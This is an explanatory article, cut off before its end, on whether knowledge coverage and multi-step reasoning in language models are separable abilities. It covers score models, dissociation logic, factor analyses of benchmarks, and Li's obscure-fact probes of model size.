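# Knowledge and multi-step reasoning in language models: whether they are separate abilities, and how to measure each

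## What knowledge coverage and reasoning accuracy mean, and what it would take to separate them

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that its developers set by training it. Most of that training is pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict the next fragment across an enormous collection of text, and its parameters come to hold a great many facts. Researchers measure these models by giving them hard questions, which usually require both knowing facts and reasoning from them. Researchers disagree about whether knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities. The answer matters to developers because, when a model keeps failing, they have to decide whether to give it more facts or more practice at reasoning.

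If it is 10:30 on a Tuesday morning in Tokyo in January, what day and time is it in New York? The obvious way to answer uses two facts: Tokyo is nine hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the reference clock for all time zones, and New York in January is five hours behind it. There are then four steps. The first is to add the two offsets to get fourteen hours. The second is to recognize that New York is behind Tokyo, so the fourteen hours must be subtracted. The third is to count back from 10:30 a.m., past midnight, to 8:30 p.m., and the fourth is to change the day to Monday.

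A model that wrongly places New York six hours behind UTC can do all four steps correctly and still answer 7:30 on Monday evening. A model with both offsets right can fail to change the day and answer 8:30 on Tuesday evening. Both answers score zero, so the score alone doesn't show whether the error was in knowledge or reasoning.

### The terms

Knowledge coverage is the share of a domain's facts that a model can state correctly without outside help. Reasoning accuracy is how reliably a model gets each step right, such as an addition, when it derives an answer from facts it has. Recall means producing a fact stored in the model's parameters. It can fail even when the fact is there, much as a person can know a name but be unable to bring it to mind.

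Testers can ask the Tokyo question in two ways. In a closed-book test, the model answers from its own parameters, with no documents or search. In a facts-supplied test, the tester writes both offsets into the question, so the model only has to work through the steps.

Some questions require looking up facts in a chain, and each lookup is called a hop. *THOR* (2026) uses the example of which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. The first hop gives Tolkien and the second gives Oxford. If a model names the wrong author at the first hop, it looks up the wrong person's university at the second, and its answer can still be coherent.

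Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. After pretraining, developers often add reasoning training, which rewards a model for long, correct chains of thought or has it imitate them.

Recall and reasoning are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by how much a model has to transform information to reach an answer, with retrieval requiring little or no transformation and reasoning requiring a lot. It treats the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need some of each. A model can also answer correctly without either, in any interesting sense, by memorisation, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats separately as the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before. A model that saw the Tokyo question and its answer in pretraining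 may repeat that answer, and would then be wrong if the clock in Tokyo showed 11:15 instead.

### A simple model of the score

Suppose a question needs k facts and n steps. A model knows any one fact with probability c, its knowledge coverage, and gets any one step right with probability r, its reasoning accuracy. If the answer is right only when every fact and every step is right, then

accuracy = cᵏ × rⁿ

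The second factor is a standard result, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives as (1 − ε)ᴺ for N steps that each fail independently with probability ε. Here are two imaginary models on questions like the Tokyo one, with k = 2 and n = 4.

| | c | r | Closed-book score (c² × r⁴) | Facts-supplied score (r⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 59.2% | 65.6% |
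| Model B | 0.80 | 0.98 | 59.0% | 92.2% |

Models A and B get the same score on a closed-book leaderboard, but they fail for different reasons. A lacks a needed fact on about 10% of questions, and on another 31% it has both facts but makes a reasoning error. B lacks a fact on 36% of questions, and on another 5% it has both facts but makes a reasoning error. Giving each model a perfect reference book would raise A's score by about six points and B's by about 33.

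In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (2003) distinguishes pure measures, which reflect changes in only one process, from composite measures, which reflect changes in several. To isolate one process from a composite measure, a researcher needs a combination rule that states how the contributions combine. The closed-book score is composite, and cᵏ × rⁿ is a proposed combination rule for it. The facts-supplied score is much closer to a pure measure of reasoning, but interpreting it still requires the number of steps, because a model with r = 0.90 over four steps and a model with r = 0.81 over two steps both score 65.6%.

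### Where the formula is doubtful

The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the odds of an error at the next. Real models build each step on the text they have already written, so one error tends to bring others. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* and conclude that the pᴺ curve they fitted to tasks of five to fifty steps is too optimistic. That does not seem to follow, because if an answer counts only when every step is right, the first error already makes it wrong and later errors can't lower the score further. Clustered errors can even make the formula too pessimistic. For example, a model might average 0.90 per step but get either all four steps right or all four wrong on any one question. It would score 90% with the facts supplied, where the formula gives 65.6%. The formula would be too optimistic if step accuracy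 fell as the working got longer, but that is a separate effect from clustering.

The quantities c and r are also not independent. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models recall more of their stored facts with reasoning turned on, even for one-hop questions, so a change intended to affect r may also affect c.

The formula also leaves out guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random whenever it fails will be right a quarter of those times. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) therefore has separate terms for memorising, reasoning and guessing. Guessing would raise A's facts-supplied score from 65.6% to 74.2% and B's from 92.2% to 94.2%, shrinking the gap from 26.6 points to 20. Open-ended questions reduce lucky guesses, but a model can still reach the right answer through errors that cancel out. If it believes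 Tokyo is ten hours ahead of UTC and New York four behind (its summer offset), both offsets are wrong but they add up to the correct fourteen hours. In the tests that Chapra and colleagues ran, 14.5% of correct answers came after a wrong intermediate step.

The formula also rules out self-correction, yet models often go back on something they wrote a few lines earlier. If A caught and repaired half of its slips, its effective step accuracy would be 0.95 and its facts-supplied score 81.5%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite self-correction in *Beyond Exponential Decay* as one objection to the argument that long outputs must fail because small errors compound. Their paper also bears on c and r because it distinguishes two kinds of error. A model that lacks a fact tends to fail the same way on every attempt, while slips in reasoning vary, so a majority vote over several attempts repairs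 the slips but not the gap in knowledge. They are synthesizing other people's results, and they admit they cannot tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

The formula also assumes that the probabilities multiply. Psychometricians, who build statistical models of test scores, distinguish two ways for skills to combine. In a compensatory model, the skills add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In a non-compensatory model, such as this formula, their probabilities multiply, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another (*Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT*, 2025). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* and found that the non-compensatory kind accounted better for language models' scores on planning problems, though the two abilities they found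 were both kinds of reasoning.

Knowledge and reasoning are probably only partly separable, because a model can sometimes derive a fact it cannot recall. A model that cannot recall New York's offset may remember that London is five hours ahead of New York and keeps UTC in winter, and derive the offset from that. Another model may remember that Tokyo is fourteen hours ahead of New York in January, so it needs one fact and three steps instead of two facts and four steps. The number of facts k and the number of steps n therefore depend on both the question and the solver, and anyone who uses the formula has to choose a decomposition and justify it.

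Despite these complications, the formula shows that two very different models can get the same score. But a single pair of scores is not enough to determine c and r precisely.

### Four meanings of "separable"

When people say that knowledge and reasoning are separable, they can mean at least four things.

- Separable by profile: models differ in which ability they are good at, as A and B do.
- Separable by cause: some changes to a model's size or training raise knowledge coverage and leave reasoning accuracy alone, and other changes do the reverse.
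- Separable by damage: a researcher can break one ability in a working model while the other survives.
- Separable by location: different internal parts of the model carry the two abilities.

Each of these four can hold while another fails. If richer developers spend more on both pretraining and reasoning training, their models will do better at everything than poorer developers' models, and the scores will fall along a single scale from weak to strong. Yet each kind of training may have raised only one of the abilities. The abilities would then be separable by cause, but the score profiles would not show it.

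Two things can also have separate locations but share many causes. The heart and the lungs are different organs, but much of what strengthens or harms one does the same to the other. Sternberg warns against a related confusion between processes, which a flow chart describes, and processors, which are parts of a machine. Two distinct processes may run on the same hardware. His test for distinct processes is separate modifiability, meaning that one manipulation changes the first process but not the second, and another changes the second but not the first. A positive result shows that the processes are separable by cause, but not whether they have separate locations.

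Separability by damage is the kind most easily mistaken for separability by location. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, give the example of blistered hands. Blisters in one place stop a person throwing a javelin but not climbing a rope, and blisters slightly elsewhere do the reverse, yet both activities use the same hand and arm. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, ran the equivalent experiment on language models. They disabled selected components and found that one ability suffered while the other was mostly unaffected. Such a result is direct evidence of separability by damage but weaker evidence of separability by location, and it doesn't show whether training could raise one ability alone.

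### One-way and two-way dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have argued for decades about what such patterns prove. They call it a dissociation when a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. A one-way dissociation is weak evidence for two abilities, because the task the patient does badly on may be harder. Chater and Ganis point out that many people who can walk can hardly run. Running demands more of the same legs and lungs, so this difference doesn't show that running and walking use different bodily systems.

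A two-way (or double) dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. A broken leg impairs running but not throwing, and a broken arm does the opposite. One task being harder than the other cannot explain both cases.

The memory patients in *Double Dissociation* (Martin Davies, 2010) show how much a second, opposite case can add. After surgery, the patient HM could still repeat back a string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. That fit the theory of the time, which held that everything reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed all that short-term memory needed and something more. A later patient, KF, could barely hold two digits in mind but learned new material normally, which should have been impossible on that theory.

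Closed-book questions have the same one-way dependence as that old theory. Answering the Tokyo question requires recalling the two offsets and then reasoning with them, so a model that recites both offsets but fails the question is like HM and shows a dissociation in only one direction. The counterpart of KF would be a model that reasons well but cannot recall the offsets. On a closed-book test, it looks like a model that is bad at both, and only a test that supplies the facts can reveal the difference.

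Two models with opposite strengths don't always show that recall and reasoning are separate abilities. Suppose model C scores 90% on recall and 70% on facts-supplied questions, while model D scores 30% and 50%. C is better at recall than at reasoning and D is the reverse, but C beats D on both tests. A single factor, such as model size, could produce all four scores if recall falls more steeply than reasoning as models shrink. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, calls this kind of pattern a resource artefact. A cross-over, in which each model beats the other on one of the tests, rules out such an artefact. Models A and B do cross over, because A wins on recall by 95% to 80% and B wins with the facts supplied by 92.2% to 65.6%.

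Showing that one ability survived takes as much care as showing that the other suffered. Sternberg complains that researchers too often take a non-significant difference as proof that nothing changed, when the experiment may have been too small to detect a change. On a 100-question test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a real five-point loss in reasoning could easily go undetected.

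Even a clean cross-over does not prove that two abilities depend on separate parts. Chater and Ganis worked through the possible faults in a small electronic circuit of seven logic gates that did two jobs, repeating its input and storing an earlier input. Five faults destroyed only the repeating, nine destroyed only the storing, and sixteen destroyed both. Yet the circuit has no separate part for each job, because the gates work together on both. Davies accepts examples like this and concludes that a two-way dissociation supports separate parts in the way that evidence ordinarily supports a theory, by making it the best available explanation, which a better one could still replace.

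## Comparing scores across many models

Knowledge and reasoning are separable by profile if real models differ as Models A and B did, with opposite strengths. The easiest way to look for such differences is to collect many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Researchers can then check whether the models that do well on knowledge tests also do well on reasoning tests, and mostly they do. It is less clear how much we can infer from this about the underlying abilities, as a small invented example shows.

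### From scores to dimensions

Suppose six models each sit four tests. Trivia and medicine ask for facts, closed-book. Logic and maths supply every fact the model needs.

| Model | Released | Trivia | Medicine | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 23 |
| Q | 2023 | 27 | 23 | 33 | 37 |
| R | 2024 | 51 | 59 | 41 | 49 |
| S | 2024 | 41 | 49 | 59 | 51 |
| T | 2025 | 77 | 73 | 67 | 63 |
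| U | 2025 | 67 | 63 | 73 | 77 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly in step). The knowledge tests, trivia and medicine, correlate at 0.95, as do the reasoning tests, logic and maths. Each knowledge test correlates with each reasoning test at 0.81, which might suggest that knowledge and reasoning are nearly the same ability.

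Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among the models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this table, the first component weights all four tests equally, so it is the overall average, and it captures 89% of the variance. The second weights the knowledge tests positively and the reasoning tests negatively, and it captures 8%. The other two capture about 1% each and reflect quirks of single tests.

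That 8% contains all the table's information about which models are better at knowledge than at reasoning. The differences are still sizable. T beats U by ten points on both knowledge tests, while U beats T by six points on logic and fourteen on maths. A single ability can't explain this reversal.

Factor analysis, a close relative, splits the variation in each test into a part shared with other tests and a part peculiar to it, and uses a few hidden factors to explain only the shared part. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores move with that factor. Two factors account for the correlations in the table, but they can be defined in more than one way. One analyst could report a strong general factor plus a weak one for whether a model does relatively better on knowledge or reasoning. Another could report a knowledge factor and a reasoning factor that correlate at 0.85. Both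 descriptions fit equally well, and converting one into the other is called rotation. Whether the table shows "one main ability" or "two related abilities" is therefore partly a choice of wording.

### Epoch AI's correlations and components

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, correlated real scores for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15 in its methods note). It used rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. The methods note reverses these two figures, apparently by mistake.

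So a model's rank in one category predicts its rank in another well. But Epoch had no category for knowledge, so the 0.68 does not measure how knowledge relates to reasoning. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* then applies component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, estimating each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component captures about half the variance, and the benchmarks that dominate it have positive weights. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has almost the same weight as a coding test.

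The second component is much weaker, and it was only borderline significant when Epoch compared its size with that of components from random tables of the same shape. Its largest positive weights are on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and its negative weights are on vision tests and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest all come from OpenAI. The component seems to reflect what one developer chose to work on, and it has little to do with the difference between knowledge and reasoning. None of the benchmarks with large weights on either component is a pure test of recall, so the analysis was unlikely to separate the two abilities.

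Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising it. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers invest in all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

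### One factor or several

The disagreement over the number of factors goes back to 2023. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next fragment of text) and reasoning. WikiFact, a fact-recall test, loaded at 0.82 on comprehension and only 0.26 on reasoning. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, loaded at 0.96 on reasoning and 0.04 on comprehension. Recall and reasoning therefore loaded mainly on different factors, although recall shared a factor with reading comprehension. But 29 models are very few for this method, and one standard measure of fit was 0.70, where analysts usually want at least 0.95.

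*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used a much larger sample and reached the opposite conclusion. A single factor explained 85% of the variance in scores across 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Ilić tried adding a second factor but dropped it, partly because the two correlated at 0.8. By that rule, an analyst would also merge the knowledge and reasoning factors in the invented table, which correlate at 0.85. Ilić had also removed the subtests that were too hard for most of the models. The remaining subtests came mostly from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and did not include formal logic or abstract algebra. With so little reasoning left in the data, a separate reasoning factor was unlikely to appear.

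A later version by Ilić and Gignac (2024) covers 591 models and twelve tests, including GSM8K. The general factor explains less of the variance, 66%, and the knowledge and reading tests share a weaker second factor. This is close to what Burnell and colleagues found. The three knowledge scores correlate with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, but with GSM8K at only 0.71 to 0.75. These correlations are about the most direct evidence in these studies that models that know more usually reason better too, though there are many exceptions.

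Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 tasks. The names of two factors suggest a split between specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, but the loadings don't match those names cleanly. GSM8K loads on the specialist-knowledge factor at 0.46, while TriviaQA, a trivia test, loads on the graduate-reasoning factor at 0.42 alongside GPQA. Maimon and colleagues also used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, and Ilić points out that such rotations make it mathematically impossible to find a general factor. The factors barely changed when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, which is good evidence that the patterns are real but doesn't show that the names fit them.

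Most of these studies derive the factors from the data. Confirmatory factor analysis instead tests how well a structure chosen beforehand fits the data. Ilić and Gignac first tried a structure with four abilities under a general one, but it gave no usable solution. After exploring the data, they tested the structure behind their 66% figure, and it fitted acceptably. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six structures against the answers of over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Among other measures, they scored how well each structure distinguished right answers from wrong ones on unseen data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their preferred structure scored 0.95 and a single general factor scored 0.90, so the extra factors helped a little.

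The general factor rises steeply with model size. After accounting for it, Hardy and colleagues found that the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder and knowledge-heavy successor to MMLU, still grew with size. The factors specific to GPQA and to BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, barely did. The researchers suggest that larger models may gain knowledge beyond their gain in general ability, but less so reasoning. However, a factor specific to one benchmark reflects whatever its questions have in common, which could include their format. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, the more flexible factor structures still fitted well.

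Many entries on this leaderboard are also modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries carry much less information than 4,000 independently built models would. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* adjusts for the shared base model in data on over 1,500 models. It reports three linked factors, running from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning, and none for knowledge.

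### A model with four axes

Epoch also combines 39 benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single score cannot capture how people compare with many models, because most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse.

A statistical model from September 2026 therefore extends the index to four axes and treats groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. Each test-taker has four abilities, a₁ to a₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a guessing floor g (0.25 for four-option questions), and four positive weights, w₁ to w₄, for how much each ability counts. In outline,

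expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The builders named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely:

- Fluid Intelligence: abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: multiple-choice tests of hazardous chemistry and biology (WMDP), the GPQA science questions, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.
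- Agentic Capabilities: long tasks that a model works through on its own, such as software repairs.
- Legacy QA: older question-answering tests.

WMDP relies heavily on recall and FrontierMath on reasoning, yet they share an axis. The data are too sparse to show from this that scientific knowledge and scientific reasoning are one ability. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the model estimates four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores.

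The axes also depended on what the builders assumed. With no extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs still differed when the builders required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis. All the runs produced the same axes only when the builders also assumed that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. That is a reasonable guess, but it favours solutions in which abilities rise together, which is the pattern in question.

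The four-axis model predicted held-out scores far better than a one-axis model did. It also separates puzzles that need almost no facts from science questions that need many, which may be as close as it comes to separating reasoning from knowledge. The comparison with people supports this separation, since the best AI models are above every human group on the science axis but below the experts on the puzzle axis. On WMDP chemistry, human specialists score 43% and the best AI model scores 81%. The four-axis model's builders attribute the AI models' lead on the science axis mainly to breadth of recall.

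### Adding skills or multiplying them

The four-axis model is compensatory because it adds the weighted abilities together before applying the curve. A non-compensatory model gives each ability its own curve and multiplies the results, as in S(a₁) × S(a₂).

Suppose a test has two skills that count equally and a difficulty of zero. One test-taker has abilities of 3 and −1, and another has 1 and 1. Both pairs sum to 2, so the compensatory model predicts 88% for both test-takers. The non-compensatory model predicts 95% × 27%, or about 26%, for the lopsided test-taker and 73% × 73%, or about 53%, for the balanced one.

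The formula cᵏ × rⁿ is non-compensatory, so better reasoning can offset missing knowledge only up to a ceiling. Model B knows 80% of the facts, so it can score at most 64% on questions that need two facts, however well it reasons. A compensatory formula has no such ceiling.

A non-compensatory version of the four-axis model did not converge, meaning that the fitting procedure never settled on an answer. A mixed form, with interaction terms added to the sum, converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. These results are not strong evidence against multiplication, because the two forms disagree mainly about models that are strong in one ability and weak in another, and such models are scarce when most models improve at everything together. Huang and colleagues fit a non-compensatory model to planning problems, and it did better than the compensatory form. In practice, a model's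 position on one of the four axes is therefore not an estimate of c or r.

### Why a high correlation does not show one ability

In each year of the invented table, the model that is ahead on knowledge is behind on reasoning. The correlation of 0.81 comes entirely from pooling the three years, because the 2025 models beat the 2023 models on both. Real data have the same problem. Epoch warns that some of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

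Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, it explained 77%, and all the correlations were still positive. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor but far from all of it. The rest doesn't prove that there is a single ability, because developers with more money can improve both knowledge and reasoning in the same year. Model size is a similar confound. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors researchers extract from scores often stand in for size, and proposes a method that includes size when estimating skills.

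Krakauer also found that the general factor weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when developers began to train reasoning directly. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separates "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". This would be the split between reasoning and knowledge. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for any significance test, and the recall group includes GSM8K, which mostly tests arithmetic reasoning.

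Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between specialised skills is also weak. With the first component removed, the remaining correlations among the five benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, but the average would have been negative whether or not any skills traded off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's five remaining values must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

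There is also reason to doubt that a general factor predicts much beyond familiar tests. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) fits two general factors to each AI system's scores on other benchmarks and uses them to predict its score on a new one. The factors explain 22% of the differences between systems on new benchmarks, or 39% when they come from Epoch's fuller table. Both figures are far below 85% or 90%, though sparse data must account for some of the gap.

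Most benchmarks also test both knowledge and reasoning, and this alone can produce a high correlation between their scores. Suppose knowledge and reasoning were uncorrelated across models and varied equally. If one test weighted knowledge at 70% and reasoning at 30%, and another did the reverse, their scores would still correlate at 0.72, close to Epoch's median of 0.73.

MMLU is a mixture of this sort. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 models and estimated one ability for the science and maths subjects and another for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but a statistical model with both predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability. Picking the top 50 models by total MMLU score would miss about 22% of the 50 that are best at the science and maths questions. As Paquin and Jain acknowledge, this split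 only roughly separates reasoning from knowledge, because college biology needs a lot of recall, and formal logic, which is in the other group, needs a lot of inference.

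## Comparing models of different sizes

Larger models tend to do better on every test, which made knowledge and reasoning look like one ability in the last section. But comparing models of different sizes can also help tell the two apart. If extra parameters raise knowledge faster than reasoning, or if developers can improve one without the other at a fixed size, then the two abilities have at least partly different causes. There is a theoretical reason to expect this.

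### Why facts need storage

If a museum is equally likely to have opened in any of 500 years, identifying the year takes about nine yes-or-no answers, since 2⁹ = 512. The opening year therefore carries about nine bits of information, and a billion such facts carry about nine billion bits. A model that stores two bits per parameter needs at least 4.5 billion parameters to hold them.

The figure of two bits is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two estimates of storage capacity: about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented facts, and about 3.6, from a later study. At the higher figure, 2.5 billion parameters would be enough.

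A procedure can take much less space to store than the answers it produces. There are 810 billion ways to multiply one six-digit number by another, and a table of every product, at 40 bits an entry, would fill about 16 trillion parameters. The multiplication method children learn at school produces every entry and can be written in a few lines of code, so a model doesn't need the table. No such rule gives one museum's opening year from the opening years of others, so a model that knows a billion opening years has to store them.

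The contrast is a matter of degree. If most museums opened after 1850, each opening year carries fewer than nine bits of information. The storage figure is also only a minimum, because a model with room for a fact still has to learn it, and that depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. Li measured how often models could name an entity or give its founding year. For entities with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages, the models averaged 73% on names and 47% on years. For the most obscure entities, they averaged 30% on names and 26% on years. Li's explanation is that text about a famous bridge repeats its name often but rarely gives the year it opened.

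If this argument is right, better training methods should improve a fixed-size model's reasoning but do little for its recall of obscure facts.

### A test made of obscure facts

To check this, Li, the chief scientist of the company Pine AI, built the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a set of 1,400 short factual questions with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It could not write questions beyond its knowledge, so Li took the harder ones from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from the publication records of computer scientists. Li also removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

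Six reference models then sorted the questions into tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest reference model that answers it.

| Tier | Example | Weakest reference model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion |
| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
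| 4 | A well-known computer scientist's field | Qwen 3, 235 billion |
| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion |
| 6 | A little-known computer scientist's field | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed |
| 7 | The country that contains Tadekho Hill | None |

A model's score is the average share of questions it gets right across the tiers. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose sizes are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores. Turning on chain of thought added only 2.3 points on average across 30 models, and nothing in the hardest tier.

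Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, and compared the results with the Densing Law, an estimate that the "capability density" of language models doubles about every three and a half months. A model's density is the size that a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's own size. If a model with 7 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 70 billion, its density is 10.

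In Li's data, doubling a model's size added about 4.5 points. If the Densing Law held for these questions, density would double every three and a half months, and a model of fixed size would gain 4.5 points in that time, or about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain at a fixed size was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This rules out the Densing Law for obscure facts but is consistent with slow progress. At the top of the interval, a year of better methods would add as many points as making a model 1.8 times larger, compared with nearly 11 times larger under the Densing Law.

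Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for other tests.

| Test | Models | Variance explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

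On tests that depend more on reasoning, model size explains less of the difference in scores, and scores rise faster among models of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, models of the same size gained about 24 points a year. Some of that gain may come from developers training on similar questions, which can't be checked from the published scores. Results on SimpleQA, the only other test of pure recall, are similar to those on Li's test, but they cover only ten models.

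### How much of the size relation Li built in

Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a weaker reference model answered them correctly and a stronger one didn't. Li treats this as a sign that a question is ambiguous, and often it probably is. But a small model can also know something that a larger one doesn't, and dropping every such case removes evidence against the relation between size and knowledge.

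The sorting into tiers has a similar effect. A question enters tier 3 only if the 32-billion-parameter reference model answers it and the two smaller ones don't. The five open-weight reference models must therefore score roughly 1/7, 2/7, 3/7, 4/7 and 5/7. A line through those five scores rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, close to the 16 points that Li found for all 93 models.

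The other 88 models weren't used to sort the questions, so the fact that they lie near the same line is some evidence. Li also left each model out of the regression in turn and found almost the same fit, but this check is limited because a reference model left out of the regression was still used to choose the questions. SimpleQA is better evidence, since Li didn't filter it. So is an earlier result that Li cites from Kandpal and colleagues, who found that recall of rare facts rose in step with the logarithm of size within a single family of models, BLOOM.

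Refusals distort the scores too, because Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. The newer model probably didn't know 30% less than the older one, so scores for cautious models are best read as lower bounds on what they know.

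The relation is also too imprecise to determine the size of any particular model. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. For some models of known size, the error is even larger. Nvidia's Nemotron has 70 billion parameters but scores like a model with 490 billion, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion but scores like one with 18 billion.

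An earlier version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the scoring code did not match Li's description and inflated small models' scores, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and revised the method. The flat trend over time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with separate terms for each developer and each family of models, without the open-weight reference models, and with and without the scoring error. The slope always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

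"Size" in these results means the total number of parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. Among these models, total size explained 67% of the variance in Li's scores, and the number of parameters used at one time explained 41%. This would be expected if facts are spread across all the parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of the gap arises because the models differ little in how many parameters they use at once.

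### Spending a fixed budget on size or on text

Li compared models that different developers had built in different ways, whereas Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained their own for *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. The computing needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments, so halving a model's size allows twice as much text for the same computing. Roberts and colleagues set nine computing budgets, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters, and looked for the best split between size and text at each budget.

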